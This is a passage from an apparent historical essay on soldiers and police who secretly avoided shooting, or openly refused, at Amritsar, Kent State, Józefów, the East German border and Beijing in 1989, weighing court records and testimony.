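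casualties per 100 rounds = 100 × *f* × *p* × *m* + *c*.

Only *f* reflects deliberate missing, but warning fire also lowers it. The invented values below reproduce the rates at Amritsar and Kent State both with every round fired at people and with half of the rounds fired harmlessly.

| | *f* | *p* | *m* | *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amritsar, all rounds at people | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 20 | 92 |
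| Amritsar, half at people | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 20 | 92 |
| Kent State, all rounds at people | 1 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 0 | 21 |
| Kent State, half at people | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.05 | 0 | 21 |

The gap between the two shootings could therefore be just as large if the soldiers at both had been equally reluctant or not reluctant at all. A rate of 92 also does not mean that 92 percent of the bullets hit.

The density of the crowd has a large effect on *p*. A bullet flying level at chest height can hit anyone in a strip about 0.4 metres wide. On average, it travels 2.5 metres before hitting someone if there is one person per square metre, and 125 metres if there is one person per 50 square metres. At the Jallianwala Bagh, Dyer's men fired into the crowds jammed at the few exits. The students at Kent State had open ground to run across, and many were already far away. The earlier hit probabilities were calculated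 for a single man lying down, so they do not apply to a packed crowd, where a soldier can miss the person he aimed at and hit his neighbour.

Dense crowds also increase *m*. Besides the bullet that killed two people in Derry, another probably killed a man and then wounded a 16-year-old. At Amritsar, according to The Tribune, bodies piled up ten or twelve deep at the exits, so a rifle bullet could have gone through several people. Others there died without being shot. The crowd trampled some, and others jumped into a well to escape and drowned or suffocated under those who followed. The official total does not separate these deaths from deaths by gunfire.

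The length of the shooting mattered too. Dyer's men fired 33 rounds each over ten minutes, with pauses to reload, and knelt or lay down to aim better. The 28 guardsmen at Kent State fired about two rounds each in 13 seconds. Dyer had time to correct any man he noticed firing high, but no officer at Kent State could have noticed and corrected one so quickly. The guardsmen also fired so few rounds that four more students hit would have raised the hit rate from 21 to 28 per 100 rounds, above Derry's.

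Derry and Kent State make the most useful comparison because their casualty rates are similar but the soldiers' accounts differ. In both places, roughly three-quarters or more of the rounds seem to have hit nobody. Many guardsmen at Kent State said they had fired into the air or the ground, while the paratroopers who hit people in Derry said they had fired at armed men. The casualty rate alone doesn't show which group had more men who meant to miss.

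### Lagos and blanks in the air

Armies also defend themselves by saying that their soldiers fired into the air. On 20 October 2020, Nigerian troops broke up a protest against police brutality at the Lekki toll gate in Lagos. Brigadier-General Ahmed Taiwo told a judicial panel that they had fired only blanks, and only into the air. Reuters' *One soldier kept dancing while he shot and later vultures circled* reported that three civilian witnesses said soldiers had shot protesters. Two of them said that other soldiers had fired into the air.

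The two witnesses who mentioned shots into the air are more credible because that detail helped the army. But they did not know the soldiers' orders, so the shots could have been warning fire or deliberate misses.

Taiwo argued that live fire into such a crowd would have caused far more casualties. This does not follow, since guardsmen at Kent State fired more than 60 live rounds and hit 13 people. A week after making his claim about blanks, Taiwo told the panel that the soldiers had also carried live ammunition. Spent casings could have helped show what they fired, because blank cartridges usually have a crimped end, unlike live ones. One witness said the troops had taken the casings away.

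## Reserve Police Battalion 101 at Józefów in 1942

On 13 July 1942 German policemen shot about 1,500 Jewish villagers, most of them women, children and old people, in a forest outside Józefów in eastern Poland. Their commander had offered to excuse men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen accepted. Others avoided shooting without saying so, often only for part of the day. Each policeman stood right behind the person he had to kill, unlike the guardsmen at Kent State, who fired from a distance.

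### The unit and Trapp's offer

Reserve Police Battalion 101 had nearly 500 men, mostly draftees from Hamburg whom the German army considered too old for the front. Christopher Browning puts their average age at 39 in *One Day in Jozefow* (1991). Most were working-class, including many dockers and truck drivers, and about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. They had grown up before the Nazis took power, in one of the least Nazi cities in Germany.

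The battalion had orders to round up the roughly 1,800 Jews of Józefów, send the men fit for work to a camp in Lublin and shoot everyone else. Major Wilhelm Trapp, a 53-year-old career policeman whom the men called "Papa Trapp", explained this to them at daybreak with tears in his eyes. He then said that any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out. After a pause, one man did. His captain, Wolfgang Hoffmann, began to berate him, but Trapp silenced Hoffmann. Ten or twelve more men then came forward. With Trapp's permission, and so without disobeying anyone, they handed in their rifles and waited for other duties.

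The battalion doctor traced a human figure on the ground and showed First Company where to rest a fixed bayonet as an aiming guide. Trucks then brought the victims to the edge of the forest, 35 to 40 at a time. Policemen paired off with them one to one, walked them into the trees, made them lie face down and fired together on a sergeant's order.

### Ways of not shooting

In *Ordinary Men* (1992), his book on the battalion, Browning estimates that 10 to 20 percent of the men assigned to firing squads either evaded the shooting or asked for release once it had begun. He bases this partly on the admission of a sergeant called Hergert that he excused as many as five men from a squad of 40 or 50 (10 to 12.5 percent). Browning says nobody can establish the number with certainty.

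The estimate is too high as a measure of hidden non-compliance, because it includes men who openly asked to stop. Browning describes five men from Second Company under pseudonyms. Four of them asked a superior for release, and only one missed on purpose and ran away. The estimate also includes men who killed many people before they quit, such as a squad whose members had each shot ten to twenty.

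The evasions began during the round-up. Some men of First Company hid together from their officers in the Catholic priest's garden. When they grew afraid that someone would notice their absence, they went back to the marketplace and jumped onto a truck that was leaving to collect Jews from a nearby village, which gave them an excuse. Others hung around the marketplace to avoid searching houses.

Some men searched houses for as long as they could because they feared that officers would pick the firing squads from whoever was standing in the marketplace. This deliberate delay would have looked like thoroughness to an officer, but the men searched in teams of two to four, so their partners probably knew they were stalling. It was also a poor way to spare anyone, since a slow search may find people whom a hasty one would miss.

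In the forest, Lieutenant Drucker kept about a third of his men in reserve so that the shooters could take cigarette breaks, and the groups soon got mixed up. After two rounds one man slipped off and stayed among the trucks. Another never took a turn. He stood where the trucks arrived and tried to look busy, which seems to have satisfied the officers, but his comrades noticed and called him a "weakling" and worse. He said he suffered no other consequences. At least one sergeant, Anton Bentheim, helped such men by advising those who asked for relief to "slink away" to the marketplace, where the number of idle policemen kept growing.

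Shooting past the victim was the hardest evasion to hide. With the muzzle half a metre from someone's neck, tilting the rifle three degrees, enough to miss a distant crowd, moves the shot by less than three centimetres. To miss by 20 centimetres, a policeman had to turn his rifle more than 20 degrees. Each policeman was also assigned his own victim, so a sergeant could see whose victim was still alive. One of Hergert's men took part in about ten shootings and then repeatedly shot past his victims, until Hergert noticed and relieved him.

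Even at this range, a miss did not prove that a man meant to miss. The men of Second Company at first fired without using their bayonets as an aiming guide, and Hergert remembered many bad shots that only wounded people. In First Company, policemen were missing "both from excitement as well as intentionally", and sergeants with submachine guns had to finish off the victims, so a deliberate miss gained the victim a few seconds at most.

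The men almost openly disobeyed an order to shoot infants on the spot during the round-up. Two policemen recalled that nearly everyone tacitly avoided shooting them and let mothers carry their babies to the marketplace, though other witnesses said that infants were among the dead in the streets. The babies who reached the marketplace were killed a few hours later. No officer intervened to enforce the order, although Hoffmann later told his men that they had not been energetic enough.

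### What the interrogations can show

Most of this evidence comes from the policemen themselves. Hamburg prosecutors began investigating the battalion in 1962, and investigators eventually interrogated 210 former members. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi Perpetrators*, fourteen men went on trial in 1967. The court convicted most of them but sent only five to prison, for terms of five to eight years that were later shortened on appeal.

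It was much safer for a man to say he had hidden in a garden than to admit shooting, which helped the prosecution. The testimony reflects this, since many policemen remembered the corpses left by the house searches but only two admitted having shot anyone during them. Some of the claims to have avoided shooting are probably false too.

The men also had a reason not to claim that they had avoided killing. Defendants in such trials usually argued that they had no choice but to obey orders, because refusal meant a concentration camp or death. A witness who said he had spent the day beside the trucks and suffered nothing worse than insults undermined that defence for everyone he had served with. His story is therefore somewhat more believable than a Kent State guardsman's claim to have fired into the air, because that claim did not harm anyone else.

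The most convincing account comes from a policeman whom Browning calls Franz Kastenbaum. In November 1964 he told his interrogators that he remembered nothing about killing Jews beyond a few small deportations. Two days later he came back uninvited and described shooting people in the forest. At first he said that by the fourth victim he could no longer aim properly, but then he corrected himself and said he had missed on purpose. He said he then ran into the woods, vomited and sat against a tree for two or three hours without anyone noticing. The deliberate miss makes him look better, but he volunteered the account and in giving it confessed to the earlier killings.

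Fourteen young men from Luxembourg served in the battalion, and two of them later published accounts stressing how little they had helped the Germans. One, Jean Heinen, claimed that Luxembourgers on machine-gun duty had held fire and faked malfunctions because machine-gunners drew so much enemy fire. That would be hidden non-compliance, though for their own safety. Neither account mentions Jews. Browning, in *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996), argues that men so keen to list their acts of dissent would have mentioned any refusal to shoot Jews.

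### Conformity or belief

Browning and the American political scientist Daniel Goldhagen studied the same interrogations and disagreed about why most of the men kept shooting. In the last chapter of *Ordinary Men*, which The Montréal Review reprinted in 2024, Browning writes that 80 to 90 percent of the men took part in the killing, although almost all of them were horrified at first. He gives most weight to group pressure. The battalion had to do the killing regardless of who shot, so a man who stepped out left a foul job to his comrades, and in a hostile country he had nobody else to turn to. Most of those who did not shoot said they were too weak, which avoided suggesting that the others were doing wrong.

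Careers mattered as well. Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann, who had asked for another assignment the evening before the massacre and got it, owned a lumber business and did not need a promotion. A craftsman who refused gave a similar reason. Browning does not dismiss antisemitism, and thinks that racism, propaganda and war had together left the men feeling no obligation to Jews.

Goldhagen, in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), argues that the men killed Jews because they thought it was right. In his view, most Germans had believed for decades that Germany had to be rid of the Jews, and Hitler only had to activate that belief. His best evidence is behaviour that group pressure doesn't explain well. One member of the battalion testified that more men volunteered for firing squads than the officers could use, both at Józefów and later. Another described policemen ordering copies of photographs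 of their operations.

Goldhagen also stresses how easily the men could refuse. Hoffmann, the captain who had berated the first man to step out, later refused in writing to sign a pledge not to steal because he felt the pledge insulted his honour. Goldhagen thinks Trapp made his offer to everyone, since one witness remembered younger men stepping forward too. If he is right, the small number who accepted the offer counts even more heavily against the battalion.

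A large number of evaders would weaken Goldhagen's argument. According to Browning, Goldhagen said that the estimate of 10 to 20 percent had no basis in the evidence. Goldhagen also excluded any testimony that cleared the speaker unless other evidence corroborated it, a rule that would exclude Kastenbaum's account of deliberately missing. The rule is a sensible guard against lying, but Browning objected that it also removes most evidence of reluctance before the analysis starts.

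Browning found a partial check in the testimony of Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew who passed as a Pole and worked as an interpreter for German police in the Belorussian town of Mir. Rufeisen, who had no motive to flatter the police, said that three of the thirteen Germans consistently stayed away from operations against Jews and that nobody bothered those three. That is 23 percent, but the group was tiny and the three men abstained openly.

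Goldhagen's theory is also consistent with evaders who were merely squeamish. Most of the men who quit at Józefów spoke of physical revulsion and gave no moral or political reason, and a man can be sickened by a killing he thinks is justified. Goldhagen's argument against peer pressure is weaker. He said peer pressure could not have made men kill against their will if the group had disapproved of the killing. But a man can fear his comrades' contempt for shirking even if they hate the killing as much as he does.

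The secrecy of the evasions gives Browning some support. Trapp would probably have excused the man who pretended to be busy by the trucks, so fear of punishment doesn't explain the pretence well. But other evaders had reason to fear their officers. When two fathers asked Captain Wohlauf to release them, he told them they could lie down beside the victims. The evaders' behaviour is also weak evidence of what the majority, who never tried to get out, believed.

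### Others did the killing

By mid-morning the officers were complaining that the shooting was too slow to finish in a day. Trapp brought Third Company in from its posts around the village to guard the marketplace, which freed Second Company to join the firing squads. Hergert suggested that only two men from each group fetch the next victims while the rest walked ahead to the next site, which made the killing much faster. Many of the policemen who had been excused from shooting still helped by guarding the route or riding with the trucks. The last victims died at about nine in the evening, some seventeen hours after the battalion had arrived. Yahad - In Unum's *Józefów*, a record of the execution sites, puts the number of dead at the main site at about 1,500, as many as the battalion had orders to shoot.

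Józefów is the clearest example in these cases of replacement, in which other men do the killing that some avoid. Suppose that 200 men had to shoot 1,500 people, an average of 7.5 each, and that 30 of them shot nobody. If the other 170 carried on until everyone was dead, they would also shoot the 225 people the 30 would have shot, and their average would rise to about 8.8. The 30 would have avoided killing but saved no one. Delay could have saved lives only if something had been about to stop the massacre, and nothing was.

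One policeman who had shot as many as twenty people before quitting said he had thought that "without me the Jews were not going to escape their fate anyway". He was probably right about his own effect, but every man in the forest could have said the same. Browning concludes that Trapp's offer "did not matter". Because Trapp could give orders, he spared more people that day than any evader is known to have spared. He released 25 Jews who worked for a local sawmill and told a wounded ten-year-old girl that she would live.

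The men came back shaken and bitter, including those who had shot all day. Browning thinks their superiors changed the work because so many men were demoralised, since a few principled objectors were no threat to the operation. From then on the policemen mostly cleared ghettos and forced people onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, where others killed them out of sight. Auxiliaries whom the SS had recruited from prisoner-of-war camps and trained at Trawniki usually did the most brutal part of the clearances. Many of these auxiliaries were Ukrainians, Lithuanians and Latvians.

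Specialists also took over at the largest shootings. At Łomazy the auxiliaries would have done all the killing if they had not been too drunk to finish. At Majdanek and Poniatowa the Security Police supplied the shooters. Policemen who could not hide their horror at Józefów later spoke of these operations with detachment and said they had only stood in the cordon. Similarly, in Milgram's obedience experiments, nearly all subjects obeyed when they did a supporting task and someone else gave the shocks.

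Under the new arrangements, each company still carried out at least one more massacre, and patrols went on "Jew hunts" for people hiding in the forests. But officers mostly chose volunteers or men they knew to be willing. Excusing reluctant men did little to hinder the killing as long as enough willing ones remained. The man who had first stepped out at Józefów went on almost every operation against partisans but on none of the hunts. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, approved of such tolerance in a speech in October 1943, saying that a man whose nerves were finished could take his pension.

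A policeman who secretly disobeyed had a better chance of saving someone on patrol than in a firing squad, because on patrol nobody else stood ready to shoot the person he spared. Some policemen said they let people go when no "go-getter" was there who might report it, much as Milgram's subjects secretly gave weaker shocks when the experimenter was not watching. These claims are as self-serving as any in the files. A later patrol could also find the same hiding place, and by the end of 1942 hardly any Jews were still alive in the northern part of the Lublin district.

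## East German border guards and the automatic guns on the border

East German border guards worked in pairs and usually faced one or two people running for a fence. A deliberate miss could save a life here, unlike at Józefów, because the fugitive might reach the West within seconds if both guards shot wide. Accounts of the border often say that many guards shot wide. After 1990, German courts examined some of the border shootings bullet by bullet, in more detail than anyone had recorded the firing in Petrograd or Amritsar. East Germany also fitted long stretches of the rural border fence with the SM-70, a device that fired when someone touched a wire.

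### What the guards had to do

From 1960 standing orders told guards to call on a fugitive to stop, then fire a warning shot, and then shoot at him, preferably at the legs. BGH (1992), a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on a killing at the Berlin Wall, describes the training guards received by 1984. They were to call out, try to catch the fugitive on foot, fire a warning shot, fire single shots at the legs, and then keep shooting "no matter how" until the escape had failed. They learned as a rule of thumb that a dead fugitive was better than a successful escape.

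By early 1989 the instructions were vaguer. According to BGH (1993), the same court's ruling on the death of Chris Gueffroy, officers insisted that nobody must get through but did not explain how guards should stop people. Officially, guards were to shoot only to disable, which they took to mean aiming at the feet or lower legs. Officers also hinted that a guard who shot a lone fugitive would not get into trouble, since he could say that the man had seemed to reach for a weapon. The judges concluded that the official instruction and the hints together formed the real order, which included killing as a last resort.

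A guard who aimed only at the feet obeyed the official instruction but did less than his superiors really expected. The court saw the guards' agreement to aim at the legs as a sign that they were distancing themselves from those expectations. Many guards also hoped to finish their service with "white gloves", without ever having shot at anyone.

The orders also changed during state visits, party congresses and youth rallies. Commanders posted more men, and guards could fire only in self-defence, at deserters or at people using heavy equipment to break through. A guard who let an ordinary fugitive go without firing during these events was following orders.

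Guards who stopped an escape received awards and money, regardless of how they did it. They feared being sent to the military prison at Schwedt for disobedience, which they thought included "conspicuous" missing. The word "conspicuous" suggests they thought a less obvious miss might go unpunished. The 1993 ruling documents this fear but does not record how many men were sent to Schwedt for deliberately missing.

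### How many people died

Hertle and Nooke (2011), in *The Victims at the Berlin Wall, 1961-1989*, counted at least 138 deaths at the Wall. Of the 100 people who had been trying to escape, 67 died from gunfire, 30 died in accidents and three killed themselves after their attempts failed. Another 30 people had no intention of escaping, and the other eight were border guards. The city of Berlin's *Victims of the Wall* gives a newer total of at least 140.

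In 2017, researchers at Berlin's Free University counted 327 deaths on the border between the two German states, which was about 1,400 kilometres long. Critics have disputed dozens of these cases. The prosecutors' official toll was 264, which appears to cover both borders. MELA Project (2019) reproduces this figure from a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. Criminal investigations covered only deaths in which another person was directly involved, which helps to explain why the official toll is lower than the other two combined.

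Deaths at the Wall fell from about eight a year before 1976 to between one and two a year afterwards. Hertle and Nooke attribute the fall mainly to better barriers, electronic alarms and closer guarding of the area in front of the Wall, so it does not show that guards became more merciful. Fewer people also tried to cross after the Helsinki Accords of 1975, when more applied to emigrate instead.

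### The shooting of Chris Gueffroy

Gueffroy was a 20-year-old waiter who expected the army to conscript him in May 1989. He and his friend Christian G. had heard that guards no longer shot at fugitives, and they thought guards were especially unlikely to shoot during a visit by the Swedish prime minister. Chronik der Mauer, a website on the history of the Wall, reports that the order to shoot was still in force and that the prime minister had already left.

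At about 11.30 p.m. on 5 February they climbed the inner wall and crawled through a signal fence, which set off an alarm. They then ran for the last fence, which was three metres high. They had homemade grappling hooks and no weapons. Two pairs of guards closed in, one from each side.

| Guard | Distance | Shots | Aim, by his own account | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter S., leader of the first pair | Over 100 m | 6 single shots | At the feet | Acquitted |
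| Andreas K., first pair | At least 125 m after his second burst | 12, in three or four bursts | Low and to the left of the fugitives | Acquitted on appeal |
| Mike S., leader of the second pair | About 39 m | None, but he shouted at Ingo H. to shoot | Expected Ingo H. to aim at the feet or legs | Acquitted |
| Ingo H., second pair | About 39 m | 3 single shots | At the feet every time | Convicted of manslaughter |

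Gueffroy was standing with his back to the fence, helping his friend up, when Ingo H. knelt and fired. One of the first two shots hit Gueffroy's foot, but he remained standing. The third went through his heart. Another bullet passed through Christian G.'s foot, and the court could not establish who had fired it.

Andreas K. may have missed on purpose. When his superiors asked whether he would shoot at people, he said no. They put him on kitchen duty, where his comrades mocked him as a "kitchen cockroach", and he eventually agreed. At the fence he set his Kalashnikov to automatic fire, by mistake according to the court. He aimed low and possibly three or four metres to the left of the fugitives. He was a very good shot, and the appeal judges accepted that he had not wanted to kill them.

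But he knew that the gun climbed up and to the right on automatic fire. A man who wanted to hit the fugitives with a burst might also have aimed low and to the left. Christian G. testified that bullets had struck the fence at head and chest height, one to three metres in front of them. The Berlin Regional Court convicted Andreas K. of attempted manslaughter, reasoning that after the first burst he knew he might kill somebody and accepted that possibility.

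The Federal Court of Justice overturned this verdict. It held that Andreas K.'s knowledge of how widely the gun scattered did not prove that he accepted the fugitives' deaths, and that the bullets in the fence could have come from Peter S. After the shooting, Andreas K. had told Ingo H. that he was afraid the fatal bullet was his. The Regional Court saw this as evidence of intent, but the appeal judges thought it fitted at least as well with a man who had tried to miss and was blaming himself for carelessness.

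The acquittal does not prove that he missed on purpose, because the judges gave him the benefit of the doubt. The best evidence that he did is his earlier refusal, made when he had nothing to gain from it. The angle is weak evidence, since three or four metres at a distance of 125 metres is less than two degrees.

Even if he did miss deliberately, he saved nobody. The fugitives ran along the fence to escape the first pair's bullets and came within range of the second pair, who did the killing instead. Guards also had instructions to cut off an escape route with fire parallel to the fence, so shots that passed beside the fugitives partly served the commanders' purpose. All four guards received medals and money, although the first pair may have hit nobody. Their company commander praised the "good performance", evidently caring more that the escape had failed than where each man had aimed.

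Ingo H. said that he had aimed his last shot at the feet as well, but the court did not believe him. He was a very good marksman, the light was good, and his weapon was accurate when it fired single shots. The Rand model used a spread of 8 mils for a rifleman in a foxhole, which gives a standard deviation of about 31 centimetres at 39 metres. The heart is about 1.2 metres above the feet, so a shot aimed at the feet would have had to stray by nearly four standard deviations to hit it.

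### What the courts made of missing and aiming at the legs

In the 1984 case, two guards fired on Michael Schmidt as he climbed a ladder against the Wall. One fired 25 rounds in five seconds from about 110 metres and hit him in the knee. The other fired 27 rounds, possibly including his warning shots, from a tower 150 metres away. He hit Schmidt in the back and killed him. Both guards had aimed at the legs and would have preferred not to kill him.

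The judges upheld both manslaughter convictions. The guards had skipped the single shots at the legs and fired on automatic, which was more likely to stop Schmidt but also more likely to kill him. They knew this and wanted to stop him even if it killed him. The court did not require proof that they wanted him dead. Andreas K. also fired bursts, but he may have pointed his gun away from the fugitives, and the judges found no proof that he accepted their deaths.

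The 1984 shooting also shows that a miss is weak evidence of intent. Men who were trying to hit fired at most 52 rounds and hit twice, a rate of about 4 percent. If each of Andreas K.'s 12 shots had the same chance of hitting, all 12 would have missed 61 percent of the time. His failure to hit anyone is therefore little evidence that he meant to miss.

Peter S.'s six shots are also hard to interpret. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that he used a pistol and apparently aimed low. A man could hardly expect to hit somebody more than 100 metres away by aiming a pistol at their feet. He may have known this, or he may simply have fired the weapon he was carrying.

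Guards in other cases also said they had aimed at the legs. In BGH (1996), four guards with their weapons on automatic faced an armed deserter, and one fired bursts at his legs. Claiming to have aimed at the legs was convenient in court because it matched the official instruction and let guards deny an intention to kill. Like the paratroopers in Derry, the guards had reason to choose the account that was safest under their rules.

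Other guards plainly meant to hit. In 1968 guards fired 17 shots at Elke and Dieter Weckeiser and killed both. The guards later admitted that they had not needed to shoot to stop the couple. In BGH (1993), a separate ruling from that October, the judges considered the case of a guard commander who had fired at least 15 rounds at a fugitive who was surrendering.

The trials cannot show what share of guards missed deliberately, because prosecutors had most reason to investigate when someone was killed or seriously wounded. Cases in which every guard shot wide and the fugitive escaped unhurt were less likely to reach court. A court examined Andreas K.'s shots because another guard had killed Gueffroy.

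When Landgericht Berlin, the Regional Court, sentenced Ingo H. again, it wrote in *Urteil des Landgerichts Berlin in der Strafsache gegen Mike S* (1994) that he could at most have shot wide on purpose, or refused the order and faced possible disciplinary consequences. It mentioned no such consequences for shooting wide. But his pair leader was beside him, shouting at him to shoot, and Christian G. already had his hands on top of the fence. If the fugitives had escaped, Ingo H., a good marksman, would have had a hard time explaining how he missed at 39 metres.

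The Federal Court of Justice overturned the guard's original sentence of three and a half years because he had acted under orders, was at the very bottom of the hierarchy and was "in a certain way" also a victim of the border regime. His new sentence was two years, suspended, although the Regional Court compared his last shot to an execution.

A guard convicted over a 1972 killing argued before the European Court of Human Rights that his conviction broke the rule against punishing people for acts that were legal at the time. In *Case of K.-H. W. v. Germany* (2001), the court found no violation and held that even an ordinary soldier could not blindly obey orders that flagrantly violated human rights. A partly dissenting opinion, available on Lexploria, objected that the guard was to some extent a victim of the system too, because the state had imposed the border regime on him under threat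 of sanctions. The judges disagreed about how much a court could fairly expect of a conscript, but they did not have to decide whether he could have deliberately missed without anyone noticing.

### How the state checked on its guards

The state tried to identify unwilling men before sending them to the border by asking each guard whether he would shoot. Andreas K. answered honestly and was ridiculed and put on kitchen duty, a much milder punishment than the military prison at Schwedt. But reluctant men may also have learned from this questioning to say yes.

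Commanders named the pairs only shortly before each shift, which made it hard for two men to agree in advance to miss or to flee together. If 30 percent of guards would go along with a deliberate miss and could choose one another as partners, up to 30 percent of pairs would consist of two willing men. With random pairing, the figure would drop to 9 percent, and even two willing men would not know that they could trust each other.

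A guard also had to consider that his partner might be an informer. A department of the Stasi, the East German secret police, worked inside the border troops and recruited informers there, mainly to prevent desertion. Commanders had good reason to worry about desertion. Hertle and Nooke count ten military deserters among the dead, and armed deserters killed three of the eight guards who died.

The judgments give the exact number of rounds fired, which suggests that someone counted the guards' ammunition after a shooting. A count can show whether a guard only pretended to fire, but not whether he missed on purpose.

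A guard could also pretend not to have seen anyone. This was easiest in the early years, on a dark night or in fog. The electronic signal fences of the 1970s made it harder because their alarms alerted everyone nearby to a crossing. When Gueffroy and his friend set off an alarm, both pairs of guards came running.

The border troops wrote a report on every attempted escape and looked for the weak points that had made it possible. The Stasi questioned witnesses, including the guards involved. These inquiries put pressure on guards, but their value as evidence is limited because the authorities put secrecy first. After Schmidt's death, the platoon leader had to sign a statement that the night had passed without incident. After Gueffroy's death, the Stasi had the regiment's written records of the shooting destroyed.

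### The SM-70

The SM-70 was an early machine enforcer, a weapon that applies force to people without a human firing each shot. It was a metal cone filled with explosive and small steel fragments. Soldiers mounted the cones at several heights on the eastern side of the fence, pointing along it, with trip wires beside them. The charge went off when a person or an animal touched a wire, with no call to stop or warning shot beforehand.

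The border troops began installing SM-70s at the start of the 1970s and eventually fitted about 60,000 of them along some 440 kilometres of the inner German border, but none on the Berlin Wall. The devices killed at least three people: Hans-Friedrich Franck in 1973, Wolfgang Vogler in 1974 and Frank Mater in 1984. They injured others, some of whom still reached the West.

East Germany denied that the automatic guns existed until Michael Gartenschläger, a former political prisoner living in Hamburg, removed one from the fence in March 1976 and gave it to the magazine *Der Spiegel*. He took a second in April. When he came back for another on the night of 30 April, members of a special Stasi unit were waiting and shot him dead.

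Nobody had to pull a trigger to fire the SM-70, so no guard could deliberately miss. That does not establish that the state built it because it doubted its guards would shoot. The rulings on Schmidt and Gueffroy offer no evidence about the motive, because both men died at the Wall.

East Germany could have installed the SM-70 to save money and cover more of the border, even if it fully trusted its guards. If one pair of guards could watch 500 metres of fence, covering 440 kilometres around the clock would take 880 pairs in each of three shifts, or 5,280 men, before allowing for leave or illness. Fence-mounted devices could cover the same stretch with far fewer men.

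The location of the devices fits this explanation better than it fits distrust of the guards. The guards in Berlin were conscripts too, so if unreliability had been the main concern, the state would have had as much reason to install the devices at the Wall as in the countryside. However, the Wall was in full view of West Berlin, where explosions would have been especially embarrassing, so the absence of the devices there doesn't settle the matter. The state may have had both motives. An order or planning paper that gave reluctant guards as a reason would be much stronger evidence than the location of the devices.

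East Germany removed the last SM-70s in November 1984. It was seeking better relations with West Germany, which had guaranteed a billion-mark loan the year before, and the devices had become an international embarrassment. Guards, fences and alarms remained. On 3 April 1989, after protests over Gueffroy's death, the East German leader Erich Honecker revoked the order to shoot escapees at the Wall.

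When an SM-70 automatic gun killed someone, prosecutors had no guard whose aim they could question, so they had to look further up the chain of command. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held members of the National Defence Council liable for killings by border guards. The head of the border troops received six and a half years in prison, and his convictions covered both people shot by guards and people who had set off mines. His later complaint to the United Nations is in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library.

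## Beijing in June 1989: officers who refused and officers who delayed

In June 1989 the Chinese army killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than a thousand, as it forced its way through Beijing to Tiananmen Square. One general had openly refused to lead his troops there. Other commanders set out as ordered but arrived late or not at all, and at least one of them probably did so on purpose. A commander who delayed could keep thousands of armed soldiers away from a crowd, while an East German border guard who deliberately missed could spare one or two fugitives.

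### Two attempts to enter the city

Students had occupied Tiananmen Square for weeks to protest corruption and inflation when Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, decided on martial law on 17 May. Jacobs and Buckley (2014), in *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light*, put the assembled force at 180,000 to 250,000 troops. On 20 May crowds stopped the first columns in the streets. Chen Guang, then a 17-year-old soldier, recalled that residents fed his unit and argued with the men for three days, following them into the toilets, until the commanders withdrew.

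Wu Renhua, a historian who took part in the protests, has done the most to establish which army units went to Beijing. He explained his method to Cao (2016) in *The Historian of the Tiananmen Movement and the June Fourth Massacre*. Official propaganda identified the units only by five-digit codes, which he matched with veterans' posts on internet forums. He counted about 200,000 troops from 14 of the army's 24 group armies, each made up of several divisions. He never obtained the units' internal reports on the operation, so his research is much stronger on where a regiment was than on what its commander intended.

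Until 3 June officers told their men not to fire first. That afternoon they received orders to reach the square by early the next day "at any cost". According to Wu Renhua, the leadership approved live fire at about 9.30 or 10 p.m. and passed the order down by word of mouth. The order did not specify whether to shoot into the air or at people, and it probably never reached some units. A soldier who fired high that night may therefore have been obeying orders, disobeying them or guessing what they were.

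### Xu Qinxian's refusal

Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based about 90 miles south of Beijing. For decades people knew of his refusal only from rumours and a few interviews. Then, on 25 November 2025, a six-hour video of his secret court-martial appeared online (Human Rights in China, *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian*, 2025). The video gives the trial date as 17 March 1990 (Small Wars Journal, *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial*, 2025).

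Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives an English version of the proceedings. On 18 May the leaders of the Beijing Military Region summoned Xu Qinxian from hospital, where he had passed a kidney stone the day before. They told him to bring 15,000 men and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the city by the 20th. He replied that this was a mass political movement and called for political means, and that the police should be enough if force was necessary. If the army had to come, he said, it could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He also objected that good and bad people were mixed in the crowds.

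When his superiors insisted that the order go through him, he answered that those who could appoint him "can also dismiss me". He then telephoned the order to the 38th's political commissar, the Communist Party's representative in its command, and said he would not lead the troops himself. In court he said he had thought the unit should carry out the order but had been unwilling to take part himself.

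Xu Qinxian openly refused the order but did not hold back any soldiers. His lawyer called this "passive non-execution" and contrasted it with obstructing the troops. The prosecutor replied that Xu had passed the order on only under pressure.

The refusal may also have been less final than it is reputed to be. *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (Torigian, 2026) reports that Xu Qinxian's fellow officers persuaded him the next day to lead the army after all, and that he gave instructions for the preparations. None of them knew that Yang Shangkun, the senior leader who had passed on Deng's order, had decided the night before to remove him. Years later Xu told the historian Yang Jisheng that he would rather be beheaded than be a criminal in the eyes of history. He had reason to sound obedient at his trial and defiant afterwards, so neither account is fully reliable on its own, but both agree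 that he told his superiors no on 18 May.

The court sentenced him to five years in prison. He served four, according to Yang Jisheng.

### The 38th Group Army under new command

The 38th's officers met to condemn their former commander and pledge obedience, and his deputy, Zhang Meiyuan, led the army into Beijing. According to the army's own history, 10,800 of its men reached the square, most of them along the western avenue. The lead troops set off at 9.30 p.m. on 3 June and took four hours to get through seven kilometres of barricades and crowds to the square. Much of the worst killing took place along this route.

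In Radio Free Asia's *Former PLA Military Driver Recalls 38th Army Commander's Massacre Rebellion*, former army driver Liu Jianguo said that the 38th Army's new leaders carried out the crackdown "with particular resolve", and that officers had worried about losing medals because of Xu Qinxian's refusal. If he is right, open refusal made the army more dangerous by replacing a reluctant general with men who wanted to prove themselves. But the 38th also had one of the most crowded routes, and might have shot as many people under any commander willing to push through. The 15th Airborne Corps killed many people on its way in from the south, although its commander had not refused anything.

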